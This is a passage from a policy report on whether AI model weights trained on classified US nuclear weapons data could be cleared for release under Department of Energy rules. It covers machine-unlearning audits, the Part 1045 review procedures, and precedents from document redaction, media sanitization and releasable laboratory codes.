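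Most practical unlearning methods for language models lack such a guarantee. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) calls them "local" because they work mainly from the forget set, and finds that their results depend on the model's training history. A method that a laboratory checks on one reference model might therefore work less well on other models with different training histories.

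Sarmasarkar and colleagues also built an audit that tests certificates. They repeatedly trained a model on a random selection of candidate examples, made it unlearn them, and then tried to tell from the resulting model which ones it had seen. Guessing better than chance gives a lower bound on ε. One method came with a proof that held only for convex losses. When they applied it to a small image classifier, whose loss is not convex, the audit found with 95 percent confidence that ε was at least 142.5. The corresponding factor, e^142.5, is a 62-digit number, so the certificate was worthless. The audit found no higher bound for any of the methods without a certificate.

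Two methods, whose assumptions held, passed the audit. For one of them, the audit's lower bound on ε was close to zero even when the certified ε was 100,000. Either the method protects data far better than its proof guarantees, or the audit missed leaks. An audit like this can refute a certificate but can't confirm one, because it may not detect every leak.

A weapons laboratory probably has enough computing power to run the audit. For each uncertified method, Sarmasarkar and colleagues used 50 runs to calibrate the audit and 10 to evaluate the method. If each run took 180 processor-hours, as in the federated project, the 60 runs would take 10,800 processor-hours, plus the time for unlearning.

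*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) argues that definitions of unlearning based on a retrained model are generally impossible to audit, because the retrained model is unknown. It proposes instead testing whether the model's outputs are statistically independent of the information to be forgotten. That test might suit a model that users can only query, but for published weights it would miss suppressed knowledge, which remains in the weights without showing in the outputs.

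### The same weights from different data

Thudi and colleagues argue that a reviewer cannot show that a model was not trained on classified data by showing that training without that data could have produced its weights. Their reason is that two datasets with nothing in common can produce the same weights, to the precision at which a computer stores them. The same weights could then count as both trained and untrained on a classified memo, and their owner could claim to have unlearned the memo without changing them.

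They compare the model to a Lego castle built with blocks borrowed from friends. When one friend asks for a block back, the builder hands over an identical block from another friend and leaves the castle alone. Likewise, if the Heron archive contains two identical memos and the laboratory has to remove one, it can leave the weights unchanged and say they came from the other. This is why they want outsiders to audit the process rather than the weights.

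Their argument concerns how the weights were made, but the Energy Department's test concerns what the weights contain or reveal. Two identical files reveal the same things, whatever their history. So proving that every training document was unclassified does not necessarily prove that the weights are unclassified. If the trainer replaced the Heron memo with handbook passages chosen to have the same effect on the weights, the model could still answer "seven". A reviewer would need to know how the trainer chose the data, and would still need to test the model.

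### Data hidden on purpose

An insider could also hide classified data in the weights. DARE UK compares this to hiding text in an image, where small changes to many numbers carry a message without visibly altering the picture. The model's answers could stay the same, so tests of its behavior would miss the message. An accomplice who knew the scheme could read the message from the weights file.

DARE UK recommends that staff read the training code, accept only standard file formats, and check that the model file is much smaller than the training data. It also describes software that saves a copy of the model when training ends and reports any later changes. The size check makes sense for simple statistical models, but DARE UK exempts some large neural networks from it. An 8-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per weight takes up 16 gigabytes. Sandia's initial share of the federated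 project's data would be roughly 0.6 gigabytes of text, so the model file would be more than 25 times as large as the text someone might hide in it.

Rerunning the training from a sealed record is a better check. If the rerun produces the same weights, nobody edited the file afterwards. The reviewer still has to read the code, because the training program itself could have hidden the data.

### How secure health-data environments release models

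The closest working practice to certifying weights comes from British trusted research environments, secure computing systems where approved researchers analyze confidential records and staff check results before they leave the system. Interviews for the DARE UK guidance covered 14 British and 6 foreign environments, and none had a mature process for checking trained models.

Under DARE UK's two main options, the environment can either keep the model on a secure server and limit who may query it and how often, or test the model and release the file. For a release, researchers hand over the model, the training code and a description of the data. Staff run the model on data they set aside, because a much lower score than the researchers reported may mean it has memorized its training data. They then simulate attacks and allow the release only if the results meet limits agreed with whoever is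 responsible for the data. The team's experiments indicated that nobody can reliably predict which models will be vulnerable, so staff have to attack each one.

The Health Informatics Centre (HIC) at the University of Dundee works in much this way. HIC's *Guidance on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models in our TRE* explains that staff look for definite proof of individual-level data in ordinary results, but for models they assess the risk that such data is present. According to HIC's *Disclosure control of AI/ML models*, a technical expert attacks the model with full access to its weights and writes a report with numerical risk scores. Staff judge the model by the worst case, keep the evidence for later audits and may refuse the release. For some kinds of models, simulated attacks are the only way to estimate the risk, according to the *Practical guide to Artificial Intelligence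 risks and mitigations for Trusted Research Environments* (2025). Approval therefore means that staff consider the risk acceptable, which is weaker than certifying that the data is absent.

Other environments are stricter. UK LLC, which holds linked records from long-running population studies, does not allow AI models to leave under any circumstances, though it expects to review this policy, which was last modified in May 2026. *Enabling AI Research within a Trusted Research Environment* (Hotchkiss, Squires and Thompson, 2025) describes how Dementias Platform UK assesses models before release and has also built a system for hosting them securely. The platform's *Safeguarding Patient Privacy in AI Development* recommends keeping releases to a minimum. Even a researcher who wants to publish a model could do so inside the environment, where others would apply to use it.

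*How to safely RELEASE-AI models* (Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets out a newer framework in 28 recommendations. The framework sorts projects into tiers by the likelihood of an attack and the harm a leak could do. Weights trained on weapon designs would presumably go in the top tier on both counts.

The comparison with RD has important gaps. The DARE UK guidance excludes models that researchers adapt from existing ones, and the weapons laboratories built their federated model this way. It also doesn't consider what someone could learn by comparing two releases. And it aims to protect individuals' records rather than the general patterns that may be secret in a weapons archive. The team found no example of a data breach from a trained model, but that was in 2022, when few environments had much experience with such models.

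### Disclosure review in US statistical agencies

The US Census Bureau has a similar rule at its secure research centers, where staff must review any output, including notes and computer programs, before it leaves (Census Bureau, *FSRDC Disclosure Avoidance Review Procedures DAP Handbook 2024*, 2024). The bureau's *Disclosure Avoidance Methods* (2023) makes researchers responsible for showing that their output meets the rules. Trained officers approve routine requests and send cases that the rules don't cover to the Disclosure Review Board. North Carolina's state budget office describes the board as an internal committee of 12 (NC OSBM, 2026).

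The 2023 handbook covers comparisons between releases. In one example, a researcher has results for 1,270 observations and for a subset of 750. Anyone with both sets of results may be able to work out something about the other 520, so the researcher must identify that hidden group, which generally has to meet the same standards as the other two. Researchers must also look for hidden groups that could be revealed by comparing their output with earlier releases or other published data. A weapons laboratory could adopt the same rule, which would require it to test what an attacker could learn by comparing its model with the public base model and with every version it had already released.

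Some agencies have begun to consider the confidentiality of models themselves. Galantucci's *Securing Confidentiality in Machine Learning Models* describes a model that the Federal Maritime Commission trained to sort confidential shipping contracts into categories. The commission worried that the model would memorize particular carriers' rates, so it explored leaving out unusual contract terms and adding differential privacy. For public use in general, Galantucci suggests letting outsiders submit data to a model without giving them the model itself.

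The Census Bureau's experience also shows that official support for a mathematical guarantee can change. After the 2020 census, the bureau protected some published statistics with differentially private noise (Census Bureau, *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy*, 2026). In June 2026 the Commerce Department banned adding noise to statistics published by the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. Jarosz, Lee and Dick (2026) report in *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* that Census officials interpret the ban as covering methods with formal privacy guarantees. The agencies can still round, combine or withhold figures, and work in the research centers is exempt. The order applies to statistics, so it has no direct effect on RD.

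*Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (Hart, 2026) notes that the Census Bureau has yet to explain how it will assess disclosure risk without formal privacy accounting. At a public meeting in August, a Bureau statistician called the balance between accuracy and confidentiality "inherently a policy decision". Hart argues that choosing ε was always a policy decision, although the Bureau had presented it as a technical one. For RD, a statistician could calculate how likely a model is to leak, but an official would still have to decide whether the risk was acceptable.

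### What a standard would have to add

NIST's 2025 guidelines help agencies judge claims of differential privacy, and the British guidance covers models trained on personal records, but neither provides a way to certify that a model lacks a listed fact. The AI Security Institute has described model evaluation as a new and rapidly evolving science.

A standard for RD would need rules for choosing the facts to test, building the reference model and counting failed attempts. It would also need to set the largest acceptable leak and the budget it assumes an attacker has. The budget may be the hardest number to choose, because RD can stay secret for decades. If the price of computing halves every two years, the same money will buy about 1,000 times as much computing after 20 years. Even if a certificate had an expiry date, nobody could recall the published weights when it expired.

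## How Department of Energy review would apply to a neural network

No such standard exists, so a laboratory that wanted to publish weights today would have to use the Energy Department's ordinary review rules, in Title 10, Part 1045 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Officials wrote these rules with documents in mind and never mentioned AI models, so we can only infer how they would apply to weights.

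Suppose a laboratory has fine-tuned a public model with 8 billion weights on its Heron archive, in which 300 of the 10,000 documents contain RD. The laboratory has run an unlearning method on the fine-tuned model and wants to publish it.

### The first review

The file probably counts as matter. If it does, the laboratory must mark it as a working paper and protect it at the highest level and category it might contain until someone reviews it. If the most sensitive documents in the archive are Secret RD, the laboratory would have to treat the model as Secret RD.

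A working paper needs a full review once the laboratory has kept it for more than 180 days, filed it permanently or released it outside the "originating activity", roughly the group developing it. The 180 days run from the last change, so a model that staff retrain every few months might stay a working paper for years. Laboratories that train a model jointly could perhaps claim to be a single originating activity, since the definition includes working groups. They could then exchange weights without a review each time.

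A derivative classifier does the first review. Classifiers can make decisions only within their own field, and must base them on a classification guide, a bulletin (a short guide on a narrow subject) or a source document whose paragraphs are individually marked. This makes it much easier to classify a model than to clear one. If the model outputs "seven" when the classifier asks about the Heron's coats, and a guide lists that number as Secret RD, the classifier can mark the weights Secret RD. If the model outputs "I don't know", the guide is little help, because it lists secret facts but probably not how thoroughly a reviewer must search before concluding that a network doesn't hold them.

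A stricter classifier might not prompt the model at all. Part 1045 defines a source document as one whose classified information is "incorporated, paraphrased, restated, or generated in new form" in new matter. Training could well count as generating information in a new form, which would let the classifier apply the archive's markings to the weights. This is probably the best support in Part 1045 for the view that weights inherit the classification of their training data. But the definition applies only if the weights contain the classified information, which is disputed. The source must also have marked paragraphs, and many RD documents may not, because the rules make paragraph marking optional for them.

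### When no guide applies

A classifier who can't find any guidance isn't allowed to decide whether the information is RD. Under section 1045.135, the case goes to the agency's RD Management Official, who may know of other guidance, and then to the Director of the Office of Classification. The Director has 30 days to determine whether existing guidance classifies the information. If it doesn't, the Director must decide whether the information is RD and report the result within 90 days of receiving the case. In the meantime, the laboratory must protect the model as at least Secret RD.

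This procedure is meant for new facts, so it fits the Heron model badly. Everyone agrees that the number of coats is Secret, but it is uncertain whether the number is still in the file. A serious test, in which an independent team attacks the weights to try to recover the number, might take longer than 90 days. Section 1045.135 sets no penalty for a missed deadline, and the model would remain Secret RD until the Director decided.

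The Director could do more good by issuing new guidance. The Department of Energy (2022) says it uses bulletins to send out decisions quickly and adds them to its full classification guides later. The Director approves all of this guidance, so one official could probably set a rule for weights without a new law or regulation. For example, a bulletin might classify weights fine-tuned on Secret RD as Secret RD unless they pass a particular set of tests.

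### Unclassified facts that are secret together

Suppose the laboratory gives up on unlearning and fine-tunes the public model again on only the 9,700 unclassified documents. The new model could still be classified. Under the association rule in section 1045.130, combining unclassified facts in a specific way can produce a classified statement. A purchase order shows that the laboratory bought 2,100 tins of lacquer for the Heron, a newsletter mentions 300 casings, and one tin gives a casing one coat, according to a supplier's leaflet. None of these facts is classified, but together they show that each casing has seven coats.

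A report that did this calculation would be classified. It is less clear whether the model would be, because nobody has combined the facts in its weights, and the model may combine them only when someone asks the right question. On a natural reading, such a model could reveal the classified statement without containing it, and doing either is enough to make it classified matter.

Under the broader concept of compilation, a large number of similar unclassified items can become classified because their "selection, arrangement, or completeness" adds enough value. If a classification guide covers the collection, a derivative classifier can apply the guide. Otherwise, for Restricted Data (RD), only the Director can decide. The rules forbid paragraph markings on matter classified this way, presumably because no single part is secret by itself, which is also true of weights.

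How well this rule fits a model is debatable. Training loses the archive's arrangement and much of its completeness, since models memorize only some of their training data. But a model lets a user query 9,700 scattered documents at once, which is arguably the kind of added value the rule covers. The laboratory would struggle to argue that a model trained on the whole archive was unclassified if officials had already classified the archive as a compilation, but it would have a much better case if they had reviewed the archive and left it unclassified.

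These rules weaken the argument for retraining, because even knowing exactly which documents the model was trained on wouldn't show that they were harmless in combination. Differential privacy doesn't solve the problem either, since it limits only the effect of each individual record.

### Removing the classified part

For internal use, a derivative classifier may cut the RD paragraphs from a document their own agency wrote, if the paragraphs are marked and an authorized person reviews what is left. Section 1045.150 doesn't allow this for public releases. The laboratory must instead send the document to the Office of Classification, or to an Energy Department official authorized to review it, and those reviewers remove the RD.

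Weights have no paragraphs to cut, so the nearest equivalent to redaction is unlearning. Read literally, the section would require government reviewers to do the unlearning themselves. More plausibly, the laboratory would apply it to a copy on its classified system and submit that copy as new matter. But unlearning does not let a reviewer see exactly what was removed, as cutting a paragraph does.

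Adapters fit the rules much better. When it is important to give the public as much information as possible, section 1045.130 calls for putting the RD in a separate "classified addendum". A laboratory that trains separate adapters on its unclassified and classified documents can withhold the classified adapter in much the same way. The reviewer still has to confirm that the laboratory trained the two separately, and to consider association and compilation, but doesn't have to look for secrets in a file that mixes both kinds of data.

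### Why reviewers can't go line by line

Declassifying matter marked as Restricted Data (RD) requires "positive action by an authorized person", who must base the decision on classification guides. A derivative classifier needs separately delegated authority to do this. In its 2022 review, the Department of Energy counted 534 certified classifiers and 180 certified declassifiers, apparently at headquarters alone. To qualify in a subject, candidates classify sample sentences and paragraphs, answer multiple-choice questions, and cite the guide topic that applies to each. The department's description of this training doesn't mention judging statistical models.

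When a member of the public requests a classified document, sections 1045.175 and 1045.205 generally require a line-by-line review. These sections don't cover a laboratory's request to release its own work, but a reviewer would probably read the laboratory's report in much the same way.

Printed 50 to a line, the Heron model's weights would fill 160 million lines. Software could read them all, but the main obstacle is that a line of weights means nothing by itself, since a single fact is usually spread across a great many lines. In a report, a line usually does mean something by itself, so a reviewer can check it against the guide and black it out without changing the next line.

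A reviewer could instead work from the guide, trying to extract each secret fact from the model in turn. Section 1045.20 might allow this, because it lets an agency ask the Director to approve an alternative to a Part 1045 procedure if the alternative serves the same purpose. A laboratory could have the department propose a set of tests in place of line-by-line review. But the section covers only procedures, so the Director presumably couldn't use it to change the standard. If a model passed every test but later revealed the number of coats, it would have been classified all along.

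Outsiders have little chance of forcing a release. The public can ask for a mandatory declassification review of many classified documents, but the Energy Department doesn't accept such requests for RD on weapon design unless the document also contains National Security Information. Part 1045 has no similar exclusion for requests under the Freedom of Information Act, but a reviewer who couldn't tell which weights contained the RD would probably withhold them all.

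Laboratory staff and others with access to RD can formally challenge the classification of information or of particular matter, and the agency must respond within 60 days. They can appeal to the Director if the answer is unsatisfactory or doesn't come within 180 days. Challenging the marking on one set of weights might be the quickest way to get an official answer.

### Output from classified systems

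Part 1045 has a separate rule for output from a classified computer system that is marked as RD. The output needs no further review if it is a properly marked working paper, or a final product that an authorized person has already reviewed and marked. Any other output must be reviewed "in accordance with § 1045.30". That section contains only definitions, so the drafters probably meant section 1045.125, which covers the review of matter.

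Each answer the Heron model gives on such a system is output. If an engineer gets two pages about lacquer from the model, a reviewer can read them line by line in the usual way. The laboratory could therefore publish some information from the model without publishing the model itself. This would be slow, because a reviewer who checked 40 answers a day would need 250 working days to check 10,000. A collection that large might also need review as a compilation, and anyone could use it to train a new model, which carries the risks of distillation.

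The weights are also output, since a training program produced them on the same system. Clearing 10,000 of the model's answers wouldn't clear the weights, because the next answer might contain classified information.

### Declassifying the facts

Under section 142 of the Atomic Energy Act, the government can also declassify the information itself if it can be published "without undue risk to the common defense and security". For most RD, the Energy Department's Director of Environment, Health, Safety and Security makes that decision, not the Director of the Office of Classification. Anyone can propose a fact for declassification.

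The decision depends on the same criteria as a decision to classify new information. The criteria in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI* include the risks of helping an adversary, effects on foreign relations, benefits to public welfare and savings for government programs. They concern the benefits of publishing a particular fact, and the public would gain very little from knowing how many coats the Heron has. A laboratory might argue that releasing a useful model would benefit the public or save the government money, but most of the model's value would come from other things it had learned.

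The Energy Department needs the Defense Department's agreement to declassify FRD and RD that relates mainly to the military use of nuclear weapons. If the Heron archive included reports on where the armed forces kept the device, both departments might have to agree before those facts could be released.

Declassification is more useful for a few leftover facts than for a whole weapons archive, which it would be unrealistic to declassify for the sake of one model. Suppose tests show that the treated model still reveals 3 of 1,000 secrets, and two of them no longer matter much. Officials could declassify those two, and the laboratory could work on removing the third. Officials would have to judge the two facts on their merits, because declassifying a fact publicly confirms it, which the no-comment policy otherwise prevents.

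### The policy review of the 1990s

In February 1995 the Department of Energy asked Albert Narath to lead a review of all its classification policy, as part of Secretary Hazel O'Leary's effort to make the department more open. The department's *Report of the Fundamental Classification Policy Review Group* (1997) describes how seven working groups reviewed more than 50 headquarters classification guides and recommended declassification actions on 62 topics and stricter protection for 137.

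The review suggests that declassifying facts would do little to help declassify a model trained on weapon designs. It favored releasing more information about hazardous materials, production and stockpiles, partly to help with environmental cleanup, but recommended little change to the rules on weapon design. A similar review today would probably declassify some of the less sensitive facts in an archive and keep the designs secret.

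Narath's group also wanted to change the Atomic Energy Act so that RD would include only data "designated by the Secretary of Energy", but the definition has not changed. Under the proposed wording, a fact that a model derived by itself would not be RD until the Secretary designated it.

The group thought that classification protects arbitrary human decisions, such as a shipping date, better than facts of nature, which skilled scientists can eventually discover. Technical methods fall in between, because there may be several ways to get the same result. By this reasoning, the Heron's cracking limit is a better candidate for declassification than its number of coats. But the group also thought that a fact other people had discovered could stay classified if declassifying it would remove an adversary's doubts about it.

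The report's closest precedent for weights is its advice on computer codes, the programs that simulate weapons. The group recommended classifying new codes if, among other things, they were "normalized to nuclear test data or other classified experiments". Normalizing a code means adjusting it so that its results fit the measurements, much as training adjusts a network's weights to fit its data. By analogy, a model trained on classified test results would be classified because of how the laboratory made it, even if nobody could recover the results from it.

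The group's reasons for protecting some data on materials support the view that weights inherit their classification. The group wanted the data to stay classified because the data "may embody empirical information" from classified experiments, so the possibility was enough. But the advice is nearly 30 years old, and the public report doesn't show whether today's guides follow it. The advice also fits the simulation models the laboratories are now planning better than it fits a language model trained on reports.

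### Moving the weights down without publishing them

If a laboratory only wants more of its own staff to use a model, downgrading the model may be enough. Under Part 1045, downgrading can mean lowering the level, such as from Secret to Confidential, or moving to a less restrictive category, such as from RD to FRD. A derivative classifier can lower the level of matter based on a guide, but not a source document. Lowering the category requires authority from the Energy Department or, for FRD, from either the Energy or the Defense Department.

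Lowering the Heron model's classification by even one step, from Secret RD to Confidential RD or Secret FRD, could let staff with the Department of Energy's L clearance use it. Under the department's *Control of Nuclear Weapon Data* (2026), they can see material in either of those categories if they need it for their work, but not Secret RD.

The legal test for a downgrade would be just as hard to meet as the test for a public release. A model that still reveals one Secret RD fact is Secret RD, however carefully the laboratory controls access to it. But a mistake would do less damage, because the users would all have clearances and the laboratory could log their questions and withdraw the model. Officials might reasonably accept weaker evidence for a downgrade, though Part 1045 doesn't explicitly provide for this.

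If weights are moved from RD to National Security Information, the government might automatically release any RD that reviewers missed years later. This could happen because once an authorized person has removed the RD, the remaining classified matter must carry declassification instructions, which may include a date. Part 1045 requires staff who notice possible RD in a document during an automatic release to stop and have it checked, but nobody would notice RD by reading a file of weights.

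### New rules in 2025 and 2026

The Department of Energy approved a new order on nuclear weapon data on August 5, 2026, replacing a version from 2011. The order does not mention AI, but it covers Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data about nuclear weapons, and its definition of matter includes digital forms, so it would presumably apply to model weights that contain such data.

Weapon data is allowed only on networks that limit each person to the specific information they need for work. This requirement would be difficult to meet with a model, even if its weights stayed classified. A laboratory can restrict access to individual reports, but anyone who can question a model trained on all the reports can ask about any of them. The laboratory might need a separate model or adapter for each group of users.

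The order also keeps three especially restricted categories, called Sigmas, which cover subjects such as the systems that prevent unauthorized use of a weapon. It bans Sigma data from SIPRNet, the military's network for Secret information. If the Heron archive included even one Sigma document, and the model learned from it, the laboratory might have to keep the model off that network. The order abolished a fourth category, Sigma 18, which had expressly included weapon design codes, but this did not declassify the information in it.

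*Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (DOE P 203.1), which the Department of Energy approved on December 29, 2025, does not state how to classify a model's weights. It requires staff to follow the markings on any data they use to train a generative model, and to consult a classification official first if they are unsure whether the data is classified. Access to a model must also match the sensitivity of the data involved. This requirement comes close to treating weights as being as sensitive as their training data, but it covers only access.

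The policy would probably not apply to the Heron model. It excludes generative AI that is part of a national security system and generative AI used in basic or applied research. It also leaves contractors, who run the weapons laboratories, under existing rules.

None of the three documents (Part 1045, the new order and the AI policy) addresses the classification of trained weights. One of the department's guides may cover it, but outsiders can't easily check, because Part 1045 restricts even unclassified guides to people who need them for their work.

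Part 1045 nearly received an expiry date in 2026. In May the Department of Energy (2026) issued a rule to carry out an executive order under which many energy regulations would lapse unless officials renewed them. Most of the regulations covered by the rule would have expired after one year, but Part 1045 would have had five years, until July 13, 2031, because of its role in protecting classified information.

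According to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), the department withdrew the rule on July 9, four days before it was due to take effect, after critics objected that regulations might expire without proper public comment. An identical proposal, the Department of Energy's *zero based regulating* (2026), was still pending at that point. If the department adopted it and later let Part 1045 lapse, weapons data would still be RD under the Atomic Energy Act, but the detailed procedures for clearing matter would be gone, which would probably make weights harder to declassify.

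## What past sanitized releases and redaction failures show

There is no public record of the Energy Department reviewing a trained model for release, so the evidence here applies to weights only by analogy. It comes from decades of removing secrets from documents, disk drives, software and measuring instruments. Officials and engineers mostly succeeded when they could locate the secret part and keep it separate, and mostly failed when they only covered it up or when it had spread to places where nobody looked.

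### Redactions that readers could undo

In 2011 Britain's Ministry of Defence put a report on nuclear submarines online with the sensitive passages blacked out. Readers could recover the passages by copying the text into another document. A PDF stores text separately from any box drawn over it, so the black boxes hid the words on screen but left them in the file. The ministry replaced the report, but it could not recall copies people had already downloaded.

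An unlearned model has the same fault if it answers "I don't know" while its weights still hold the number of coats on the Heron. The document is easier to fix because an editor can delete the letters and then search the file for "seven" to confirm they are gone, while no comparable search works on weights.

Readers can sometimes recover even properly deleted words. In most typefaces "seven" is wider than "five", so the size of the gap may show which word was there. Other documents can also reveal what was cut. Burr (2006), in *How Many and Where Were the Nukes?*, compares the 1999 and 2006 releases of a 1964 memo from the Secretary of Defense to the President. The reviewers had made different cuts on at least 19 pages, so a reader with both versions could see more than either set of reviewers had intended. Burr also used the Pentagon's published reports to fill in several of the American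 missile numbers that reviewers had cut from a 1967 State Department memo. Those numbers had been public for decades, so this did no harm, but the same method could expose a real secret.

### Restricted Data on the open shelves

Redaction requires someone to notice the secret first. In the 1990s federal agencies declassified large series of old files, some of which contained RD that nobody had removed. In 1998 Congress told the Energy Department to find out how much had been released by mistake. The Department of Energy's *Report on Inadvertent Releases of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data* (1999) describes an audit of about 948,000 pages, which found documents totaling about 14,890 pages with RD or FRD. In three of the four file series involved, the documents already carried the correct markings.

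Agencies must now review old records page by page, unless a file series is "highly unlikely" to contain RD or FRD, as the Department of Energy's *RD/FRD Indicators* (2026) explains. The department also went back through records that were already public. By August 2006 it had reviewed 204 million pages at a cost of nearly $22 million, according to Aftergood (2006), in *DOE Reports on Inadvertent Disclosures of Classified Info*. Burr reports that it had withdrawn 6,640 pages, or about one in 31,000. The Department of Energy's *Twenty-Fifth Report on Inadvertent Releases of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data* (2007) covers another 4 million pages. The rate varied widely from one review to the next:

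| Report to Congress | Pages examined | Pages with RD or FRD | Per million | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, August 1999 | 948,000 | 14,890 | 15,700 | Department of Energy |
| Fourth, August 2001 | 28 million | 60 | 2 | Department of Energy |
| Twenty-first, May 2006 | 2,591,400 | 9 | 3 | Department of Energy |
| Twenty-second, August 2006 | 465,000 | 736 | 1,600 | Aftergood |
| Twenty-fifth, May 2007 | 4,031,160 | 1,193 | 300 | Department of Energy |

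The 1999 figure is more than twice Burr's total for the whole program up to 2006, so it was probably counted differently. It may include every page of each affected document. The other rates still differ by a factor of several hundred, which suggests that the missed pages were concentrated in a few collections.

Markings did not reliably prevent release. Of the 515 documents in the 2007 report, 307 were improperly marked, which may have contributed to their release. But 117 of the 137 Army documents, the largest group, were properly marked and still reached the public.

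These rates give a rough idea of how much RD a laboratory might miss if it retrained a model on the unclassified part of an archive. Suppose the Heron archive's 9,700 unclassified documents average ten pages each. At the overall rate up to 2006, about 3 of those 97,000 pages would contain RD that reviewers had overlooked. At the rate in the August 2006 report, about 150 would. A weapons archive could have a higher rate than the State Department's files because RD is much more common in it, or a lower rate because its staff know what to look for. A spot check could easily miss the overlooked RD, because at the overall rate a random sample of 10,000 pages has a 72 percent chance of containing none.

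The mistakes seem to have done little damage. In 1999 the department had compelling evidence that someone had obtained and used the information in only one case. That information concerned a past deployment of weapons abroad, not their design. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inadvertent Disclosures of DOE Classified Info Drop Sharply* (2006) calls nine pages in 2.5 million a "vanishingly small error rate" and criticizes the department for apparently accepting no error. Under the U.S. Code, the department must still report new discoveries to Congress every even-numbered year.

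That criticism is reasonable for paper records, because a page that reviewers miss reveals only what is on it, and an archivist can take it off the shelf. Published weights could reveal facts from anywhere in the archive the model was trained on, and nobody could take them back.

### The Sandia slides

An incident at Sandia shows how far a secret can spread before anyone notices it. The laboratory ran an 11-month course for new nuclear weapons staff, and an experienced employee compiled a briefing for it from open sources. According to Sandia National Laboratories (2022), the employee never marked the briefing or sent it for classification review, and managers trusted the employee's expertise. In 2012, a new program manager looking for interesting pictures opened the briefing and recognized classified material.

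By then the author had made about 47 versions, dating back to 1997, according to the violation notice quoted in *Sandia Facing Significant Fine from DOE for Unauthorized Disclosure of Classified Information* (Bradley and Tabirian, 2015). The author had presented versions at public venues at least three times. About 300 trainees had access to electronic copies, and foreign nationals had been able to access one of the servers involved for more than eight years.

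Sandia's first attempt to clean a server missed some versions of the 2012 briefing because staff searched for its title, and each version had a different one. *Sandia's Very Expensive Lesson* (King, 2016) reports that a later search of 146 million files found 31 more copies. Classifiers also reviewed more than 700 presentations on the organization's servers, about 20,000 slides in all. The only classified ones were by the same author. An unlearning method that works from a list of documents can fail in the same way as the title search if the list leaves out a copy with another name.

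Even people who could read the slides disagreed about whether they were classified. Several trained classifiers had seen the briefing over the years without objecting. When Sandia asked how many slides were classified, the answers ranged from 1 to 22 by its 2022 account, or from 11 to 21 by King's account, before officials settled on 13. The review was difficult partly because much of the information belonged to another agency, and Sandia struggled to find a classifier who knew the subject. Reviewers would probably find it even harder to agree about a file of weights, which they can't read.

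The Department of Energy's *Preliminary Notice of Violation* (2015) cites six violations and proposes a penalty of $577,500. Sandia argued that the sensitive information came from public sources and had been widely available for decades. The department's enforcement office rejected this argument, and Sandia had to pay the full amount, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Sandia Fined Over $577K For Unauthorized Disclosure of Classified Information* (2015). A laboratory whose model reveals RD is unlikely to avoid a penalty by arguing that the model learned it from the internet.

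### Clearing, purging and destroying drives

Deleting a file from a computer usually leaves its contents on the drive until other data overwrites them. NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, also known as SP 800-88, defines sanitization as making access to the data infeasible for a given level of effort. SEM's *NIST 800-88 Guidelines for Media Sanitization Explained* sets out the three levels:

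- **Clear** usually means overwriting every location that a user can address, which protects against simple recovery methods.
- **Purge** makes recovery infeasible even with state-of-the-art laboratory techniques.
- **Destroy** does the same and leaves the drive unusable.

On this scale, an unlearned model that withstands ordinary questions has at best been cleared. It would count as purged only if it withstood a capable attacker who had the weights.

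Government agencies often destroy drives that have held secrets because overwriting can miss data. The user can't address some areas, such as worn-out sectors the drive no longer uses, and solid-state drives move data around by themselves. The National Security Agency's *Storage Device Sanitization Manual* (2026), which covers the agency's own equipment, gives staff three options for an ordinary magnetic hard drive: erase it with a strong magnetic field and then bend its platters, grind it up, or burn it at more than 670°C. For a newer type that uses heat to record data, burning is the only approved method. Staff must then complete a separate review before releasing even the remains.

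According to the manual, some methods that were once acceptable no longer are, because drives have changed. Treatments for weights can also become outdated as attacks improve.

Destroying a drive also makes economic sense, because proving that it is clean would probably cost more than replacing it. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a model, because all of its value is in its weights. A laboratory therefore has a reason to accept weaker evidence of erasure for a model than for a drive.

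Secrets can also remain in equipment that people don't usually think of as storage. The NSA manual treats a monitor as a storage device if an image has burned into its screen. In April 2017 someone at Sandia discovered classified information in the memory of electronic test equipment that staff had not marked or protected. According to the Department of Energy's *Enforcement Letter, National Technology and Engineering Solutions of Sandia, LLC* (2018), the sanitization procedure covered only one type of equipment, and staff had no process for recording what they had sanitized. A laboratory that tested an unlearning method on one model and then used it on others could make a similar mistake.

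Cryptographic erasure best suits a laboratory planning a release. The drive encrypts everything from the start, and the owner later destroys the key. Finding and destroying a short key is much easier than finding every trace of the data. Training a separate adapter on the classified documents has a similar advantage. Both methods require planning before any secret data arrives, and both depend on the software working as promised. NIST's latest revision therefore discusses how an organization can establish trust in a vendor's implementation.

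### Releasable versions of laboratory codes

The weapons laboratories already share software closely related to classified work. A physics simulation typically has a program that solves the equations, a set of data on materials, and an input file that describes the object. Los Alamos developed MCNP, which tracks neutrons and other particles through matter. Approved outside users can get it under export controls and use it for work such as designing reactors and radiation shields. An input file describing a weapon would be classified, but it is separate from the program, so Los Alamos doesn't have to remove weapon designs from MCNP before sharing it.

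If a program includes a sensitive feature, developers can build a version without it. Livermore has offered companies a reduced version of its ALE3D code, ALE3D4I, that leaves out some controlled features. Developers can also write a new program that never contained anything sensitive. Livermore's LULESH solves only one simple blast-wave problem with a known answer. It imitates the way much larger simulation codes use a computer, so chip makers can test their hardware on it.

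Reviewers can read source code line by line, build the program themselves and confirm that a feature is missing. There seems to be no public count of how often they make mistakes. The hardest programs to review are probably those with constants adjusted to match classified tests, because the classified information then affects ordinary-looking numbers in many places. The department's policy review of the 1990s recommended classifying new codes of this kind, and weights trained on RD are more like those codes than like MCNP.

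A laboratory could copy the MCNP arrangement by letting a model search its classified reports instead of training on them. The reports would then be like the input file, so the laboratory could share the weights without them. However, outsiders would not benefit from the reports.

### Instruments that answer only yes or no

An inspector verifying that a country is dismantling warheads as agreed might need to confirm that a sealed container holds a real warhead without learning its design. Engineers have developed information barriers for this purpose. A radiation detector measures the object, a computer inside the same sealed instrument compares the result with a fixed standard, and the inspector sees only a green or red light. The raw measurement never leaves the instrument and is erased afterwards.

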